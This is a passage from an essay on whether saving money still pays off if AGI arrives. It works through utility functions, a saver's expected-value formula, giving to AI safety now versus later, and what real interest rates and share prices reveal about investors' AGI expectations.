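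This is convincing about comfort, since a person can sleep in only one bed, but less so about positional goods. If everybody becomes a thousand times richer, the best beach still goes to the highest bidder, so having more savings than the other bidders helps as much as it does now. But savers cannot all gain this way, because if a hundred families each put aside another $10,000 to buy the same beach, the same family will win it and pay more. A saver with $200,000 would lose to a billionaire with or without the extra $10,000. Positional goods therefore mainly give people a reason to save if they are already close to winning, perhaps in a smaller contest such as the one for the best house in a village.

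The reader answered that more resources might let him live twice as long. Bodies and computers need usable energy to run, so for someone who uses a fixed amount each year, twice as much energy would last twice as long. Kokotajlo accepted the point for people who value a very long life almost in proportion to its length, if lifespan depends on wealth and the government does not guarantee it to everyone. He doubted that he valued his own life that way, and many people may not. Someone who cares 1% less about each year than about the year before would value a second thousand years of life no more than two extra days now.

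Money might also buy a better mind. Another reader pointed out that people today can use their intelligence to make money but can hardly use money to become more intelligent, and expected AGI to reverse this. The reader thought a billionaire might give up everything for four times the intelligence and twice the energy. This is a serious exception to Kokotajlo's argument, but the upgrade may not cost a fortune. If it is a drug or software, extra copies should cost little to make, and ordinary people could probably afford one. Great wealth would make a lasting difference only if a mind needed more computers as it became more intelligent.

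Some unselfish aims could also use any amount of resources, just as Ada and Ben could always use another galaxy, but others have a limit. Rudolf calculated that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before 1% of it, given to foreigners, came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. At the 18% annual growth in Korinek's scenario, this would take 67 years. After such a gift, money saved to end poverty would no longer be needed for that purpose, whereas it could do a great deal of good now.

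### How much is another dollar worth?

Economists describe these differences with utility functions, which assign a number to how much a person values a given amount of spending. With linear utility, ten times as much spending is ten times as good. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of utility, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 a year is as good as going from $50 million to $100 million. Utility can also approach a ceiling, as it might for someone who wants only comfort. In the table, c is spending as a multiple of what the person spends today.

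| Utility | Gain from doubling today's spending | Gain from going from 1,000 to 2,000 times today's spending | Value of one more dollar at 1,000 times today's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ceiling: 2 − 2/c | 1 | 0.001 | a millionth of its value today |
| Logarithmic: log₂ c | 1 | 1 | a thousandth of its value today |
| Linear: c | 1 | 1,000 | the same as today |

Most people probably have a mixture of these. One commenter on Rudolf's essay told Kokotajlo that a single want with logarithmic returns is enough to make money valuable after AGI, if AGI makes that want easier to satisfy. The commenter suggested making digital copies of oneself as an example.

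### The saver's calculation

To decide whether to save another dollar, a person can multiply four numbers:

s × h × G × m

s is the chance that people survive and stay in control, and h is the chance that, if they do, the saver's claim will be honoured. G is how many times the saved dollar's purchasing power grows, and m is how useful an extra dollar will be then compared with now. Saving is better than spending only if the product of these four numbers is above 1.

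Suppose a woman spends $50,000 a year, and s is 80%, h is 50% and G is 100. Each dollar she saves is then worth 40 future dollars on average, so saving is better than spending as long as a future dollar is at least a fortieth as useful to her as a dollar today. How useful a future dollar is depends mostly on what she would otherwise have to live on.

| Her yearly spending after AGI without the extra dollar | Value of saving it, logarithmic utility | Value of saving it, utility with a ceiling |
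|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
| $50,000 | 40 | 40 |
| $500,000 | 4 | 0.4 |
| $5 million | 0.4 | 0.004 |

With linear utility the value would be 40 in every row.

The usefulness of a further dollar determines the result, because it varies far more than the other numbers. If she were certain that people would stay in control and honour her claim, every figure would be only 2.5 times as large, and none would move from below 1 to above it. Faster growth would raise her returns but also make each future dollar less useful. If her investments and her other income both grew 100-fold, each future dollar would be a hundredth as useful under logarithmic utility, and the two effects would cancel out. Extreme pessimism about property could matter more. If she thought there was only a 1% chance that anyone would honour her claim, saving would stop being worthwhile for her in the second row but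 not in the first.

She does not know which row she will be in. Suppose she will have either $5 million a year from the state or only $5,000. With logarithmic utility, saving the first dollar is worthwhile if the chance of getting only $5,000 is at least about 1 in 670. This threshold may be too low, because a state that let her become poor might also be less likely to protect her investments. If her investments were only a tenth as safe in that case, the chance of poverty would have to be at least about 1 in 66, which is still small.

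A person with $5,000 a year to spend would not need to save much. If she saved $20,000 and it grew 100-fold and paid her 5% a year, her annual spending would rise to $105,000. Another $20,000 would raise it to $205,000, slightly less than double. Saving a little is therefore valuable insurance, while saving much more makes sense mainly for people who want something that can use unlimited resources. Saving makes less sense for people who can barely pay their rent, since a dollar is very useful to them today.

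Kokotajlo and the commenter disagreed about how to treat the risk that everyone dies. The commenter advised people to plan mainly for long-lasting futures they can affect. Kokotajlo told another reader that savers should still discount their savings by the chance of disaster, even if they can't prevent it. He was right, because people at least get something from money they spend before a disaster. But the commenter had already conceded this, adding that the effect is small unless disaster is likely. A 20% chance of disaster reduces the value of saving by only a fifth.

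### Saving money to give away later

Kokotajlo accepted that people with global aims could still use money after AGI, but he thought they would do much better to spend it beforehand, for example by lobbying AI companies to change the values they give their models. He guessed that others were spending billions of dollars to influence AGI, while about $100 trillion would be available to spend afterwards. If current spending is $10 billion, $1 million is one part in 10,000 of that total, but only one part in 100 million of the money available later.

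The commenter thought this comparison went too far, because most of the later money would be spent on different things. People now spend less than 3% of their income on broadly altruistic causes, and very little of that on the distant future. An altruist could trade with the majority, perhaps by giving up any claim to the Earth in exchange for space resources that few others wanted. Patient altruists could also increase their share over time.

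The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so a saver with $1 million owns two billionths of it. He thought good investments might make up for the risk of confiscation, leaving the saver with a similar share afterwards. He estimated that trade and patience could then give the saver more than ten times the influence that share suggests, or at least 20 billionths.

For comparison, he supposed that donors would give AI safety $10 billion before the most important decisions were made, and that another $10 billion would cut the risk of human extinction by about 1 percentage point. At that rate, $1 million would cut the risk by about one in a million. He wrote this as "10e-6", which means ten in a million. This is probably a slip, because he concluded that giving now was about 100 times better than saving, which follows from one in a million and his rounded figure of one in 100 million for saving.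 Using 20 billionths for saving instead makes giving now about 50 times better.

The effect of the second $10 billion is a guess, but the guess would have to be badly wrong to change the answer. Saving would be at least as good as giving only if that money cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points or less. The calculation also assumes that the donor would value the future about equally whoever controlled it. A donor who thought other people would waste 98% of its value would see little difference between preventing extinction and owning a small share of the future.

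The commenter agreed that giving now looked better with these numbers, but he thought other reasonable numbers could reverse the result and was not sure that altruists should save nothing. Kokotajlo's conclusion is still stronger for donors who have found a good way to influence AI. Donors who haven't have more reason to wait, although there may be fewer decisions left to influence after AGI.

### What interest rates should show

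Investors would have less reason to save if they expected AI either to make people very rich or to kill them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that both expectations would raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People who expect to be much richer later want to borrow and spend now, when each dollar matters more to them. People who expect to be dead have no use for savings. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

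With logarithmic utility, the relationship is simple:

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)

The real interest rate is r, the yearly growth in people's spending is g, and ρ measures how much less they care about next year than this one. If ρ is 1% and g is 2%, the real rate is about 3%. If g is 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative growth, the rate is about 31%. If everyone were sure that 30% growth would begin in five years, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 16% a year.

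A small chance of such growth has a much weaker effect. Five years of growth at 30% instead of 2% would make people 3.4 times as rich, so a dollar would be only 30% as useful to them. A 10% chance of this would make the ten-year bond worth 7% less today, which would raise its yearly rate from 3% to about 3.8%. A 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the time the bond is due would raise the rate to about 4.1%.

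Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. Real rates also rose when forecasters expected more growth and when important new patents gave people reason to expect it. The researchers repeated the test with ordinary bonds, using inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and got similar results.

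This is good evidence that the link exists at ordinary rates of growth. But the long periods overlap, so the graphs contain fewer independent observations than points, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. Also, none of the four countries has grown at anywhere near 30% a year.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that expected growth could lead people to spend sooner or to save more, depending on the kind of growth. If they expected AI to invent an expensive treatment that added fifty years to their lives, for example, they might save more to afford it. The simple version of the argument also assumes that savers will share in the growth. Workers who expected the owners of machines to receive nearly all of it would have good reason to save while they still had wages, which would push interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative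 AI Expectations* (2025), which extends this line of work, predicts that households could change how they save and invest years before transformative AI arrives.

### Why share prices could fall while dividends rise

The price of a share depends on its future dividends and on how much investors discount them. In the simplest case, the price is D/r, where D is a constant yearly dividend and r is the discount rate. A share that pays $4 a year is worth $100 at a rate of 4%. If AI doubled the dividend to $8 but raised the rate to 10%, the share would be worth only $80. Trammell and Patel expect dividends to rise but accept that a higher discount rate may make share prices fall. Somebody who planned to live on the dividends would still gain, but somebody who planned to sell the shares to buy a house would lose.

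Which effect is stronger depends on how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another, which economists measure with another elasticity of substitution. If it is one half, each extra point of growth adds two points to the interest rate, and share prices fall because the higher rate outweighs the faster dividend growth. If it is above 1, share prices rise. In a forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reverse this condition, apparently by mistake, but they are right that economists disagree about this elasticity's value.

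They give three other reasons why share prices reveal little about when investors expect AGI. Shares would be worthless if everyone died, so fear of AGI lowers their prices while hope raises them. A government might take the profits of a successful AI company. The successful company might also be privately owned, so its value would not appear in any stock index. This last reason is weaker now that the public can buy shares in Anthropic.

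A reader replied that chip makers' shares are still a useful measure when compared with other shares. Chow and colleagues had calculated that investors could earn 162% over the long run by betting that real rates would rise, while Nvidia's shares had gained about 161% in less than a year. That is a fair point about which companies will profit from AI, but demand for chips can boom without AGI.

Another reader thought that donors who want to influence AI should own AI shares even if the market prices them correctly. They would have more money if AI becomes extremely important, which is when it can do the most good, and would lose money if AI matters less than they expect, when they need it less. This argument is sound for donors who can sell in time. Worried workers want the reverse from a safe investment, unless AI is also what threatens their wages.

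### What interest rates show in late 2026

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument, in another forum post, real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either such AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. Real rates are now much higher. YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026) lists the real rate on ten-year American government bonds as 2.06% in July 2025 and 2.36% a year later, compared with a long-term average of 0.99%. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the rate for 2 December. Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) reported the slightly higher figure a few days later.

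The rate on ordinary ten-year bonds has followed, reaching 5.34% around the start of October, the highest since 2002. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase since February came from real rates rather than fears of inflation.

The increase has several possible causes besides a belief in explosive growth. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had borrowed almost $220 billion through bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The American government was on course to borrow another $1.9 trillion this year. Heavy borrowing by AI companies shows that they expect to profit from data centres, but it isn't evidence that households expect to become rich or die. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) adds that lower investment in housing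 has so far offset the effect of the data centres.

According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly through investors' expectations of more growth. They consider inflation and government deficits more important. If expected growth also caused a fifth of the rise in the ten-year real rate since July 2025, it would have added about 0.17 percentage points. In the earlier example, this corresponds to roughly a 2% chance that 30% growth will begin in five years.

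Even a fifth may be too much. Brooks (2026) notes in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that AI shares fell sharply in early November, when investors worried about tighter rules for data centres, yet long-term interest rates hardly moved. He concludes that government debt is driving rates. One week is weak evidence, but a more careful study also finds no upward effect of AI on rates.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, estimate that the real interest rate investors expect in the long run, after temporary shocks have passed, has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. They added up its changes during three-day periods around major AI releases from late 2022 to September 2025. If AI were responsible for the rise, the rate should have gone up during those periods, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending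 on how they estimated it. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the overall rise, and central bank news explained none, so they call the rise a puzzle.

They suggest that new AI models may have led investors to expect lower inflation or to save more because the future seemed less certain. Their method would miss beliefs that changed gradually between releases, and their data end before most of this year's increase. Still, their result makes it hard to treat high interest rates as a sign that investors expect AGI soon. The simple formula also gives a real rate of about 3% for ordinary growth of 2%, without any AI.

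Savers can benefit from these rates whatever caused them. At 2.95% above inflation, $10,000 would grow enough in ten years to buy what $13,400 buys today, provided the American government survives and pays its debts. That is far less than the 100-fold growth in the example, but it does not depend on AI companies succeeding.

### Should people still save for retirement?

Elon Musk's advice not to worry about retirement savings assumes that abundance will arrive and that ordinary people will receive enough of it. If he is wrong, following the advice would cost people a lot. Someone who saved $10,000 a year at a 5% return would have about $664,000 after 30 years, but only about $331,000 if they saved nothing for the first ten years while they waited to see what happened. If Musk is right, the person who saved from the start would have given up $100,000 of spending over those ten years, a real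 loss but not one that would leave them poor.

Kokotajlo's advice is harder to dismiss because it takes account of war, redistribution and the loss of human control. But most of his reasons support saving less rather than nothing. A person could accept his argument about planets and still keep enough to live on in case they lost their job to AI years before any government agreed on a basic income. Money they could withdraw at short notice would be more useful than a pension locked until age 60.

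Rudolf said that his argument made people's finances over the next two to ten years more important, and that they should think about this. But he hoped they would not respond by taking a well-paid job in finance. He argued that if AI is about to make everyone's position in society permanent, the years before then are the best time to attempt something ambitious.

Scott Alexander makes a similar case in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He argues that if the next few years are people's last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to make a mark on the world. His joking proof is that anyone who could change the world could get rich by having others pay them to do it, or not to do it. He compares spending those years on a larger fortune to living in classical Athens and trying to become its richest olive merchant.

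Alexander expects future historians to study the people of this period closely, because there will be so many historians and so few people to study. According to Christian tradition, a woman named Veronica gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to his crucifixion. She became a saint with churches all over the world, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. Alexander asks readers whether they would rather have helped the future turn out well or own "a moon 20% bigger than the rest of us". He suggests giving to a cause they believe in, making art, discovering something or taking part in the debate.

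His proof is weak, because many ways of changing the world do not pay. Someone who exposes a dangerous AI project may lose their job, and the people they protect will probably never pay them. With logarithmic utility, a 20% bigger moon is also worth as much as a 20% pay rise now, which is more than his joke suggests. But the comparison works well for people who already have all the comfort they want. It also fits Kokotajlo's point that influence over AI is cheaper now than it will be later.

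Alexander's well-off readers can take a year off from making money without risking their rent. A nurse with no savings has less freedom to do that, and the first few thousand dollars she saves could matter far more to her than the next million would to them.
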